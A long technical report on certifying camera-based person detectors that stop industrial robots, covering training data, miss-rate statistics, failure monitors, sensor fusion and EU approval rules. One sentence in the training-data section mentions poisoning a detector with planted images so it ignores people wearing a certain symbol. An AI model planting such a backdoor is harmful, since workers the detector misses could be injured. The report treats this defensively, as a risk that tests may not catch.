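There are good arguments for allowing public image collections in the training data. They show far more people than a factory could photograph, and a network trained only on the staff of one hall might fail to detect visitors. The early layers of an image network mostly learn simple features such as edges and colours, which are much the same everywhere. And if the manufacturer tests the detector thoroughly on independent images from the hall, it may not matter much where the training images came from.

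EASA's guidance partly supports this view. A developer who uses a ready-made model has to check that its intended task, design domain and performance suit the new use, and switch off functions that aren't needed. The data requirements then apply to the test set, and the developer doesn't have to supply separate training and validation sets. The developer can rely on the supplier's documents for evidence about the training.

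But if those documents are inadequate, EASA's objectives for the training process apply to the developer. One objective is to provide evidence that the training can be reproduced, which a manufacturer can hardly do if it downloaded the network without detailed training records.

The more fundamental objection is that if the training data take the place of the missing specification, a detector trained on unknown images has an unknown specification. The public images may also be unsuitable. Kurzidem and colleagues report that most public datasets for person detection show people standing or walking, and that many contain little variety in clothing or protective gear. A test can reveal such gaps only if someone thought to include the right cases. Records of the training data could show where to look for them. Tests are also unlikely to find a weakness that someone planted, for instance by adding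 images that teach the network to ignore anyone wearing a certain symbol.

Retraining on documented images from the hall only partly addresses the objection. Developers often freeze a network's early layers when they retrain it, and those layers still depend entirely on the original images.

A detector trained on poorly documented public images doesn't meet the same data requirements as one trained on a controlled dataset. It may still be acceptable if the manufacturer openly bases the case on test results and uses a larger and more varied test set to compensate. That seems easier to defend at PL b than at PL d, where the tests have to establish more. The manufacturer also needs its own unpublished test images, because public ones may have been in the training data.

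### Monitoring the detector in use

Once the detector is in use, somebody has to notice when new lamps, new overalls or a moved shelf take the hall outside the detector's written domain. EASA's objectives include monitoring whether the model is still within its design domain, detecting unfamiliar inputs and recording data during operation. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect such drift and any loss of performance. The automotive lifecycle has an outer loop for the same purpose, but Kurzidem and colleagues leave its details out of their study.

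Some of this monitoring is simple. A light meter can show whether the hall's lighting is still within the permitted range, and a manager can be required to report new work clothes before anyone wears them. Finding misses is harder, because a detector that overlooks a worker doesn't raise an alarm.

The thesis system shows how easily a factory could lose the relevant evidence. It made ten or more recognition attempts a second, and its database soon grew too large, so the students stored only the attempts in which it recognised an authorised person. This is sensible for access control, where the dangerous error is to admit a stranger, because those errors stay on record. But a person detector that stored only its detections would keep no record of the people it missed. Storing everything is hardly practical either, because three cameras that each take ten images a second produce 864,000 images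 in an eight-hour shift.

A second sensor can show which images are worth keeping. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* page describes a joint demonstration with Fraunhofer IGCV in which the camera system supplements conventional protection such as light barriers. Such a system could save the images whenever something interrupts a light barrier but the detector reports nobody. Most of these images would probably show carts, but a person could sort through them quickly, and any that showed a worker would be a confirmed miss. The factory would collect this evidence while the light barrier still protected its staff.

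The confirmed misses can go into the training data for the next version, which then needs its own final test. The detector shouldn't update itself this way during operation. EASA's 2024 guidance and the first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 both exclude models that keep learning in use.

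## How often may the detector miss a person, and how is that shown?

The data case requires a "sufficiently low" miss rate, which nobody can test without a number. Kurzidem and colleagues took their number from PL b, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. On their test set of 2,520 images, the detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 labelled people, a miss rate of 0.2518.

One person in four is far too many, even for a test set made difficult on purpose. But the arm doesn't have to depend on a single image. Suppose the system looks at several images in a row and stops the arm if any of them shows a person. It then fails only if the detector misses the person in every image. If the misses are independent of each other, the probability of this is the miss rate multiplied by itself once for each image, so the number of images n has to satisfy:

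0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵

Eight frames give 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is slightly too high, and nine give 4 × 10⁻⁶. Kurzidem and colleagues conclude that combining nine consecutive frames would meet the requirement, provided the frames are statistically independent.

The rule increases false alarms. If the detector wrongly reports a person in 1% of images, and these errors are independent too, nine images produce at least one false alarm 8.6% of the time.

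### From one approach to one hour

The calculation compares the PL b limit, which is a rate per hour, with 0.2518⁹, which is the probability of missing one person on one approach. The two can be compared directly only if one person approaches the arm per hour. With ten approaches an hour, nine frames give about 4 × 10⁻⁵ missed people per hour, four times the limit. To meet the limit, the probability of a miss on each approach would have to be below 10⁻⁶. Ten frames give a probability slightly above that, so the system needs eleven.

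| Approaches per hour | Frames needed for PL b | Frames needed for PL d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 60 | 12 | 13 |

The correction is suspiciously small. PL d is ten times stricter than PL b, yet by this arithmetic a detector that misses a quarter of the people reaches PL d with one or two extra images. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that misses in different images are independent, which makes each extra image cut the risk to a quarter of its previous value.

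Waiting for more images also takes time. At 30 images a second, 0.27 s pass between the first image and the ninth. The worker and the arm can approach each other at 2.6 m/s, so the required distance in the example hall grows by 0.69 m, from 1.35 m to 2.04 m. Waiting for eleven images would add 0.87 m. At ten images a second, waiting for nine would add 2.1 m.

Cameras can see a worker crossing an open floor long before the worker reaches the stopping distance, so the delay may make little difference. The extra distance matters when someone steps out from behind a cart.

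### Misses that repeat from frame to frame

Kurzidem and colleagues also state their condition as the absence of systematic errors. Right after the calculation, they show two such errors from their own laboratory, a person bending down to tie a shoe and a person behind a carried box. By their own evidence, the condition doesn't hold, and they leave the remedies to the next round of development. They calculated the nine-frame figure as what would be possible without systematic errors and didn't measure it on sequences of images.

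Consecutive frames provide little independent evidence. At 30 frames a second, a worker walking at 1.6 m/s moves about 5 cm between frames, so the second frame shows nearly the same posture, clothing and background as the first. A detector that misses the worker in one frame will probably miss them in the next.

The table compares three assumptions, all starting from the measured rate of 25%. In the third column, the correlation between misses in consecutive frames is 0.9, and it falls gradually as the frames get further apart. In the last column, the detector never detects 1% of people, for instance because they wear protective suits, and its other misses are independent. The 0.9 and the 1% are invented for illustration.

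| Frames | Independent misses | Strongly correlated misses | 1% of people never detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 22% | 2.4% |
| 9 | 0.0004% | 14% | 1.0% |
| 30 | practically zero | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 132 | practically zero | 0.0009% | 1.0% |

With strong correlation, the system needs 132 frames instead of nine to get below 10⁻⁵ (0.001%). That takes more than four seconds, long enough for a worker to walk 7 m. If there is a group of people whom the detector never finds, no number of frames is enough. At ten approaches an hour, the 1% amounts to one missed person every ten hours, or 10,000 times the limit for PL b.

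### How many approaches a test needs

A manufacturer could count misses in realistic approaches without considering what causes them. If the detector's true miss rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate compatible with zero misses at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n for small rates.

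| Trials without a miss | Miss rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 | below 4.9% |
| 300 | below 1% |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% |
| 300,000 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | below 1 in a million |

At ten approaches an hour, PL b requires the three million trials in the last row. A team that staged one approach a minute, eight hours a day and 220 days a year, would need 28 years to run them. A single miss in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million.

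Even millions of video frames can be weak evidence, because many of them show the same approach. A camera recording 30 images a second produces about three million frames in 28 hours, but at ten approaches an hour, those frames show only about 280 approaches. The evidence is weaker still if the same few workers make all of them.

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) found a way to get an hourly figure from much less data. Their system estimates the positions of 13 of a person's joints from two camera images, predicts where they will be over the next 0.4 s and puts a sphere around each prediction. They set the sizes of the spheres using separate recordings, a technique called conformal prediction. The robot may carry out a movement only if it can stop before touching the space the person might occupy. A prediction fails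 if any joint ends up outside its sphere.

Their calculation has three factors:

- The probability that a prediction fails, which they put at 1.3%.
- The probability that a failed prediction leads to contact. They replayed the failures in 265 billion simulated placements of the person around the robot, and four ended in contact.
- The number of safety checks per hour, which is 900,000 at one every 4 ms.

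The result is at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, at 99.999% confidence. This is just inside the limit for PL d.

To account for correlated frames, Thumm and colleagues divide the number of test sequences by a measure of how long failures persist, then calculate the confidence limit. With the correlation of 0.9 used above, that measure would be 19, so one second of video at 30 frames a second would count as fewer than two independent frames.

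But the figure covers less than a miss rate for the example hall would. It applies only when one person is in view the whole time, and Thumm and colleagues leave the case where people enter or exit the workspace to future work. The calculation therefore excludes a worker whom the cameras never detect. The test recordings also show only one person. The simulated person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour, and in a busier cell the rate would probably rise roughly in proportion to that time.

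They also count a failure as dangerous only if contact follows, whereas a conventional hourly rate counts any fault that stops the safety function from working when needed. They call their result necessary but not sufficient for PL d, because the standard also requires measures against systematic faults, and their system has no backup if a component breaks.

### What a pass after 60 trials supports

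Actual acceptance tests are far smaller. DGUV Test, the testing and certification organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, has a procedure for cameras that warn the drivers of construction machines about people nearby. The procedure, *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (GS-BAU-71, 2026), has been valid since February. It requires a test person to stand in at least 20 positions in full view and at least ten behind a cover that hides about a third of the body. Each position is tested twice, once with a high-visibility vest and helmet and once without.

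That makes at least 60 trials, and the system must detect the person and give a warning in all of them. Passing all 60 supports a miss rate below about 5%. The rules on postures can also be read more strictly, as requiring about 146 trials, which would support a miss rate below about 2%. A detector that misses one person in a hundred would have a 55% chance of passing 60 independent trials.

The procedure has some good features. The tester covers the sensor before each trial and then uncovers it, so the system has to find a motionless person without help from earlier images. The postures tested include kneeling. The system must also not mistake a barrel-sized cylinder for a person, even when the cylinder has a high-visibility vest on it. This catches detectors that have only learned to respond to bright orange.

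But the test conditions are mild. The machine stands still, the light is at least 50 lux, and there is no heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke. The test does not require anyone to crouch, lie down or wear a protective suit. The detection time must not exceed 300 ms, but the tester may take it from the manufacturer's documents.

The test was never meant to establish PL b. *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz* (Beckers, 2025), an article in the accident insurers' journal, explains that a rigorous safety proof for AI is currently difficult, so the insurers' test bodies treat such systems as assistance functions. These formally do not count towards the required risk reduction and may only supplement existing protection. If the camera misses someone, the other measures still have to be adequate. In the example hall, the detector itself is supposed to stop the arm, so a certificate under GS-BAU-71 would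 provide very little evidence about whether it can.

Buyers of warning systems accept similar figures. The British construction company Balfour Beatty requires a detection accuracy above 95% in its *Human Form Recognition Camera Specification* (2026), which covers cameras on excavators, dumpers and other machines. The specification also includes a test for difficult cases, developed with the vehicle testing company MIRA, but it doesn't define accuracy. If it means that up to 5% of people go undetected, ten approaches an hour could produce a miss every two hours on average.

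### Measurements on working postures

Published miss rates for industrial person detectors are scarce, and some of the best evidence comes from developers. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) tested how posture affects detection. They work at Gritt Robotics, whose robots move among crews building solar farms. Photographs of kneeling and standing workers usually differ in many ways besides posture, so the team used 200 computer-generated construction scenes. They placed the same human figures at the same spots, first upright and then in working poses taken from real site images, such as kneeling or bending.

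Among 968 figures, the detector missed 45% of those standing and about 62% of those in working poses. A kneeling person takes up less of the image, which explains part of the difference. In a smaller group of 130 figures that hardly overlapped, the gap was 29 percentage points, and it was still 18 points when the researchers shrank the standing figures to the same height as the posed ones.

The absolute rates probably understate how well a detector would do in a real hall. The team trained this one on only 200 construction photographs and no synthetic images, and it found 87.5% of people in a separate set of photographs. Swapping one set of computer-generated figures for another changed the result by 17 points, as much as changing posture did. But the posture comparison used the same figures and scenes throughout, so it is good evidence that some postures are systematically harder to detect.

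Agarwal and colleagues also found a reason such weaknesses persist. Their automatic labelling process discarded images in which it couldn't reliably estimate a person's joints. By four different checks, kneeling and bent-over workers passed this filter only about a quarter to two thirds as often as other people. A developer who collects more images of crouching workers could therefore lose most of them before training. The researchers haven't confirmed the four checks by hand, but their advice is still sensible. They recommend keeping an image for training the detector if the box around the person is right, even if the joint estimates are poor.

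Detectors also miss more people whose bodies are partly hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested several pedestrian detectors on road images. Hiding joints of the lower body raised the miss rate by about 21 percentage points, compared with 12 points for the upper body and 5 for the head. A loaded cart hides the lower body of a worker behind it from any camera mounted at cart height. People standing with their legs together were also harder to detect than people in mid-stride.

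These two studies used different detectors and images, so their results don't together give an expected miss rate for the example hall. In both, as in Bricher and Müller's factory experiments, misses cluster in particular situations, which is why the nine-frame argument fails.

Gauthier, Burlet-Vienney and colleagues (2026) identified 92 companies that deal in proximity detection and interviewed seven suppliers for *Prevention of Collisions Between Mobile Machinery and Pedestrian Workers*, a study funded by Quebec's occupational safety institute, IRSST. The suppliers acknowledged that AI cameras may fail to detect someone lying on the ground and that detection of crouching people remains uncertain. Data sheets often omit the detection limits or state them inconsistently, which makes products hard to compare. The study reports no measured miss rates, so a factory that wants a miss rate would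 have to ask the supplier or run its own test.

### What several cameras and motion detection repair

Kurzidem and colleagues sort the dangerous misses they found into three classes. The last column of the table lists cases that each remedy does not resolve.

| Class of failure | Example | Remedy | Cases still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A carried box hides most of the body | Cameras at several angles | A person hidden from every camera |
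| Unusual pose | Crouching, lying, tying a shoe | Conventional motion detection | A person who keeps still |
| Unexpected appearance | Fire protection suit, uniform | More varied training images | Clothing that nobody thought to include |

Extra cameras help with occlusion because a box that hides a worker from one camera often doesn't hide them from another, but they don't correct the shared network's systematic failures to detect people. Fraunhofer IKS's *Person and Object Detection* also lists a detector for individual body parts, which can detect a visible arm or head when the rest of the person is hidden. The page describes the combined system as reliable but gives no miss rate for it.

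Motion detection can't tell a worker from a cart, so the system needs a rule for when motion should stop the arm. It could stop the arm for any movement not attributed to a recognised cart. A crouching worker who shuffles sideways would then stop the arm even if the detector missed them.

The rule would still fail for a worker whom the system mistakes for part of a cart, and for one who stands still. The detector is also more likely to miss someone standing still, because people standing still often have their legs together, which makes them harder to recognise. The two methods may therefore fail on the same person more often than expected of methods that work on different principles.

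Retraining on more varied images is the only one of these remedies that can remove a known weakness from the network itself, but the retrained network then needs new tests.

### Monitors that look for the detector's mistakes

Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and adds a monitor that warns when the detector is likely to be wrong. Many monitors look for images unlike those in the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. The assumption is that unfamiliar images cause the misses.

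Thumm and colleagues built such a monitor into their system. It scored 0.998 at separating ordinary images of people from images of tigers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the ordinary test recordings, however, it removed only two of 436 failed predictions. The other failures occurred on images that the monitor classified as normal. If the detector misses a worker tying a shoe in a familiar hall, the monitor may well fail to flag it for the same reason.

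*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) therefore trains a monitor to predict the detector's misses. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of a second image network trained on much broader data, and raises an alarm when the two disagree. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, the detector alone missed 36% of people. In the images that the monitor accepted, the detector missed 15.5%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

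Cutting the rate by more than half is an improvement, but 15.5% is still far too high for a safety function. At 30 images a second, a 5% false alarm rate means one or two false alarms every second. The arm would hardly move unless the system waited for several alarms in a row, which again adds time and distance. On unfamiliar kinds of image, such as cartoons, sketches and photographs taken in bad weather, the detector found only 34% of people on average in the images that the monitor accepted. The figure was 71% for the bad-weather images, which are closest to real working conditions.

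In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) measured how quickly false alarms increase as a monitor becomes stricter. They looked for frames of driving data from lidar, a laser distance sensor, in which a detector had missed at least one road user. Their monitor examines a short sequence of frames, which worked slightly better than examining one frame at a time.

| Share of faulty frames caught | Share of good frames with a false alarm |
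|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | over 90% |

The monitor would have to raise an alarm in most good frames to catch nearly all the bad ones. Using the detector's own confidence as a warning sign did worse than guessing, probably because frames with many objects contain both more misses and more confident detections. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, and explicitly not as a standalone safety mechanism. The exact figures don't carry over from lidar in traffic to ceiling cameras in a hall, but a monitor that allowed the arm to work normally would probably still fail to flag many misses.

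### Tracking people across frames

Tracking software fills brief gaps in detection by estimating a person's current position from their last known one. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops a known object after nine missed frames in a row. In its example of a stopped car ahead, five further misses lead to a crash.

A factory could set a longer limit than a car can, because a worker who was beside the arm a moment ago can't have left the hall unnoticed. The system could assume that the person is still there until a camera detects them walking away. The arm would then sometimes wait for someone who left long ago.

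Some monitors use successive frames to find errors rather than to fill in missed detections. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) mentions one that looks for flickering, since an object shouldn't keep appearing and disappearing from frame to frame. This monitor would catch the error if the detector found a worker only in every other frame. But if the detector misses someone in every frame, there is no flickering to find, and a tracker has no earlier detection to carry forward. Tracking and consistency checks therefore help most with the misses that already average out over several frames.

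### What a second type of sensor has to achieve

Most of the suppliers whom Gauthier and colleagues interviewed recommend combining technologies. Each technology has gaps. Radar works in darkness, smoke and dust, but it reacts to every object and has trouble detecting people who move slowly. Radio tags on workers' clothing work even when a shelf blocks the view, and they seem practical in a hall with trained staff. But a tag system can't detect a visitor without a tag, and the receiver may miss a single tag worn on the chest if the worker lies face down.

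The required reliability of the second sensor depends on how many people the first one misses. Suppose the camera system never detects 1% of people, and a second sensor independently misses 1%. Together they miss one person in 10,000. At ten approaches an hour, that is one missed person every 1,000 hours, 100 times more than PL b allows. To reach PL b, the second sensor may miss at most one in 10,000 of the people the camera system overlooks. The two sensors must also have no weakness in common, and a test would have to show this for the people the camera system overlooks, not just on average over everyone.

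A safety laser scanner is the obvious candidate. It can have difficulty detecting very dark clothing, but engineers can measure and test for that. In the example hall, the scanner could stop the arm for anything that comes within 1.35 m. The person detector would then be only an assistance function in Beckers's sense, slowing the arm earlier when someone approaches. The factory would no longer need to prove a one-in-a-million miss rate for the detector, but the arm would again stop for every cart that passes within 1.35 m.

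## What approval does a learned safety function need, and what has obtained it?

If the person detector itself has to stop the arm, EU law can require an outside organisation to approve the detector before anyone uses it, even if the factory has already tested it. This applies from 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006.

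### Which detectors need a notified body

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. A notified body always has to assess products in Part A. For products in Part B, manufacturers may still do the assessment themselves, but only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). (A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has officially recognised, so that following it counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers.)

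Two of the six entries in Part A concern machine learning. According to a European Parliament summary, one covers safety components that rely on machine learning for a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machines with built-in systems of this kind that have not been sold separately. For these machines, the notified body assesses only the built-in system.

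A safety component can consist entirely of software. To count as one, it must be sold separately and be meant to fulfil a safety function, its failure must endanger people, and the machine must be able to run without it. A camera system that recognises people fits this description. A factory that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the owner of the example hall isn't exempt just because it doesn't sell the machine. The regulation exempts machines designed for temporary use in research laboratories, which probably includes the Fraunhofer set-up.

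### Does a frozen network count as "self-evolving"?

The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that a developer trains once and then freezes, like the detector in the example hall.

Manufacturers' representatives tend to think that fully trained AI falls outside both entries. Metalltechnische Industrie's *Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026), a set of slides from an Austrian trade association, takes this view and cites recital 55 of the regulation. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) takes the same view of systems that can no longer learn or develop.

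Testing organisations read the term more broadly. Intertek (2025) argues that the risk comes from how a system acquired its behaviour, whether or not it is still learning, so a pre-trained network with fixed parameters would count. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* notes that no official definition exists. Its working definition covers any software that uses machine learning and works from generalisations drawn from data, even if all training took place before use.

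Both sides have a commercial interest in their answer, since manufacturers would save the cost of an assessment and testing organisations would earn the fee.

Parts of the regulation support each reading. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards that arise later from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, which makes little sense for a network that never changes. But it forbids a machine from changing its own settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the changes could lead to a hazardous situation. A person detector that kept retraining itself in the hall would have great difficulty complying. If Part A covered only such detectors, the strictest procedure would apply to products that hardly anyone could legally sell.

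A frozen detector also fits the criteria for adding a product to Part A fairly well, which include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. The wording seems to support the narrow reading but the purpose seems to support the broad one, so a manufacturer who relies on the narrow reading takes a legal risk.

The dispute has a limited effect on detectors that companies sell separately, because Part B already lists protective devices that detect people.

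| | If frozen networks count | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Detector sold separately | Part A: notified body | Part B: notified body, unless harmonised standards cover everything |
| Detector built into the robot | Part A: notified body, for the detector only | Probably the manufacturer's own assessment, since neither part lists robot arms |
| Policy with no safety function | Manufacturer's own assessment | Manufacturer's own assessment |

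EUROGIP, the French occupational risk organisation, reported in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (August 2026) that no harmonised standards for AI were yet available under the regulation. IEC TS 62998-1 is only a technical specification, so it doesn't take their place. Until suitable standards exist, a separately sold detector would probably need assessment by a notified body under either reading. The dispute matters most to robot makers who build a detector into their own machines.

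### Waiting for the Commission's guide

The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, and one of its five drafting subgroups deals with AI in safety functions. *Machinery Experts Group Meeting 07 November 2025* (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2025) reports that this subgroup had 41 members and expected draft texts by 12 January 2026. The experts still disagreed in April 2026, when the *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2026) noted a "wide variety of positions". The subgroup's leader therefore wrote a basic proposal for everyone to comment on.

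The Commission published the first four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat belts, vibration and overhead power lines, in October 2026, and its expert group endorsed them on 5 November. The draft on AI safety functions still lacked full approval within the editorial group, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page the CE-marking software company last updated on 11 November.

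Even a finished chapter wouldn't end the dispute, because the Commission has confirmed that the guide is not binding. When the expert group discussed an unclear rule on seat belts in April, member states pointed out that courts would follow the legal text.

Several industry associations asked that the two AI entries not apply until at least 24 months after the guide has settled the question. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposes any postponement. IBF Solutions said it was unknown whether the request would succeed, and the amendments the EU adopted in July 2026 contain no such delay. As the law stands, the obligation starts in January 2027, although its central term has no agreed meaning.

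### What Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed

The July amendments are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July. It addresses an overlap between the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A robot with a learned person detector would have had to comply with both.

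The AI Act sorts product laws into two sections. For products covered by Section A, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply alongside the product law. For products covered by Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly, and the technical requirements have to come through the product law. The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amended articles, which specify the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements must reflect. Those parts cover risk management, the quality of training and test data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, among other subjects. The data rules are probably the most important for the detector in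 the example hall, because machinery law would then directly require the kind of evidence in the detector's data case.

EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will no longer need a separate assessment under each law, but notes that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. Until recognised AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those recognised under the AI Act, once those are available. Notified bodies may therefore have to assess learned detectors for about 18 months before the detailed AI requirements apply.

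The term "self-evolving" also affects the 2028 requirements, which will apply only to AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. That status depends partly on whether product law requires an outside assessment, so a built-in frozen detector that Part A doesn't cover could also fall outside the 2028 requirements.

The omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Functions meant only for user assistance, convenience or better performance don't qualify. However, a component can also count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. A lawyer could argue that the bracket-sorting policy meets this condition, because a bad movement might injure a worker. The partition weakens that argument, since the arm should stop regardless of what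 the policy does. The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrower, because a component must both fulfil a safety function and be dangerous if it fails.

### Why manufacturers gain from keeping the policy out

Suppose two companies sell the same robot arm with the same policy. One relies on the policy to steer around people and counts this as a protective measure. If trained networks count as self-evolving, a notified body has to assess the policy, probably again after each significant update. The other gives the policy no safety role and uses a separate person detector, so its notified body assesses only the detector.

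A third company could use a certified laser scanner for the stop and present the learned detector as an assistance function that only slows the arm earlier. Neither AI entry would then apply. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, describe the distinction between assistance functions and safety-critical control as a borderline case that manufacturers should settle early.

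This incentive is mostly good for safety, because nobody yet knows how to assess a general policy for a safety role. But it also means a company gets little legal benefit from showing that its policy avoids people well.

Keeping the policy out of the safety functions avoids the outside assessment, but the manufacturer's general risk assessment still covers the whole machine. The European Union's requirements in Annex III include the following:

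- The manufacturer must identify hazards from intended use and from foreseeable misuse.
- The machine must not drop or eject anything it is holding.
- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received a stop command.
- The control system of a self-evolving machine must not let it act beyond its "defined task and movement space".

Conventional software can enforce a movement space by blocking any command that would take the arm outside it. The defined task is harder to enforce, because workers type new instructions into the policy. The manufacturer could define the task as sorting small metal parts, but it can easily foresee that somebody will ask for something else. An outside assessor would probably question the manufacturer about this, whereas a manufacturer doing its own assessment may accept a vague answer.

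Updating the policy is also relatively easy. A change made after the sale counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires certain additional protective measures. A planned new version of the policy behind an unchanged safety layer would not count as one.

Knut Sandven, head of the Norwegian sensor maker Sonair, says in Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* that in the United States, the integrator who sets up the robot cell and the local authority give final approval at installation. They can use a certificate under international standards as evidence, but they still have to judge the complete installation.

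### A learned camera sensor at SIL 1

At least one company has obtained certification for an AI camera system as a safety function. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces that the company's NeuraSafe sensor meets SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of the parent standard for electronic safety systems. The sensor detects people in a danger zone and can stop a machine or keep it from starting. Invanta calls it the world's first certified camera sensor of its kind.

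The certificate shows that an assessor was willing to approve a safety sensor of this type, which was not obvious given the state of the standards. But SIL 1 is enough only for small, slow arms. The arm in the example hall is too fast to qualify, so its safety functions need SIL 2 or PL d.

Invanta's announcement doesn't name the certifier or give a miss rate, so buyers can't use it to tell how the assessor dealt with crouching workers or unusual clothing. The company also sells a cheaper camera, NeuraSmart, to supplement other protection. In 2025 the company was working on higher safety levels.

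A functional safety certificate is also different from the type examination that the Machinery Regulation requires. According to the European Commission, type-examination certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but a product affected by the new AI requirements needs a supplementary certificate covering those requirements.

Manufacturers can already apply for the new examination. Dancert, the certification body of the Danish Technological Institute, is a notified body under the Machinery Regulation. The institute describes itself as one of the few European organisations approved to examine self-evolving safety functions, and gives the example of a camera that detects people around robots. The availability of the examination does not show that any detector has passed it.

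### Agility and NVIDIA: still before certification

The US company Agility makes Digit, a humanoid robot that works in warehouses and factories. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) announced on 22 June that Agility would build Digit's person detection using parts of a new NVIDIA product, Halos for Robotics. Agility planned to have the robot's safety software and AI components inspected before "final third-party certification". The system was therefore still in development at the time of the announcement.

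Halos combines a computer module, system software and example applications. The module has a separate safety processor with its own power supply and clock, and NVIDIA describes that processor as capable of SIL 3. The separate processor helps against random hardware faults, but not against blind spots in a detector that runs on the module.

NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory. It checks whether a partner has integrated the Halos parts correctly and issues an inspection certificate, which the partner takes to an independent certifier for approval of the complete system. The US accreditation body ANAB has accredited the laboratory. The independent certifier's decision still deserves more weight than the inspection certificate, because NVIDIA is inspecting products built on its own technology and also leads the group writing ISO/IEC TS 22440.

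### The forklift with its own protection muted

One Halos application has gone a step further. TÜV Rheinland has inspected NVIDIA's safety concept for driverless forklifts that load trailers. Inside a trailer, a forklift's sensors can mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, so the vehicle crawls or stops. The concept uses cameras in the building to decide when the forklift may ignore its own safety sensors. It works as follows:

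1. A learned system detects and tracks people and forklifts in the camera images.
2. A second program combines the reports from different cameras. It discards reports that arrive too late or fall below a confidence threshold.
3. If the forklift is inside the trailer and the system finds nobody in the loading area, the safety processor mutes the forklift's own protection.
4. As soon as the system reports a person entering the area, the processor switches that protection back on.

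A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and unfamiliar images, such as those caused by a failed lamp. If it finds a problem, the forklift's own protection comes back on.

This gives the learned detector a more dangerous role than it has in the example hall, where a separate laser scanner could still stop the arm after a miss. In the trailer concept, a miss can leave a working conventional protection switched off while a worker walks towards the forklift. The monitor helps with broken lamps and steam, but probably much less when the detector overlooks a person in a clear image. Thumm and colleagues found this weakness in their own monitor.

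The system should require high confidence before it concludes that the area is empty, but less before it reports that somebody has entered. If it needs high confidence for both, it will ignore a faint sighting of a half-hidden worker. Developers can adjust these thresholds, so how reliably the system detects people depends heavily on how each warehouse sets them.

NVIDIA concludes that the arrangement gives higher throughput and more reliable protection than onboard sensors alone. The higher throughput is plausible, but supporting the safety claim would require a measured miss rate for people entering the loading area, which NVIDIA's description doesn't include. TÜV Rheinland inspected the concept, so a warehouse would still need approval for its finished installation.

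### Certified 3D sensors that don't recognise people

Two other products have reached the safety level that the arm in the example hall needs, by measuring where objects are instead of classifying them. Sonair's ADAR One uses ultrasound echoes to locate objects in three dimensions, across 180 degrees horizontally and vertically. The certifier exida assessed it at SIL 2 and PL d, with a dangerous failure rate below one per million hours.

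Sandven argues that sound is "fundamentally deterministic", because an echo either returns within a certain time or it doesn't. Light obeys physical laws too, so the sensor probably differs from a learned camera system mainly in its decision rule. An engineer can vary a test object's size, distance and material and measure where detection fails. Posture and clothing may still affect the echo, but the sensor doesn't have to be trained to recognize a crouching person.

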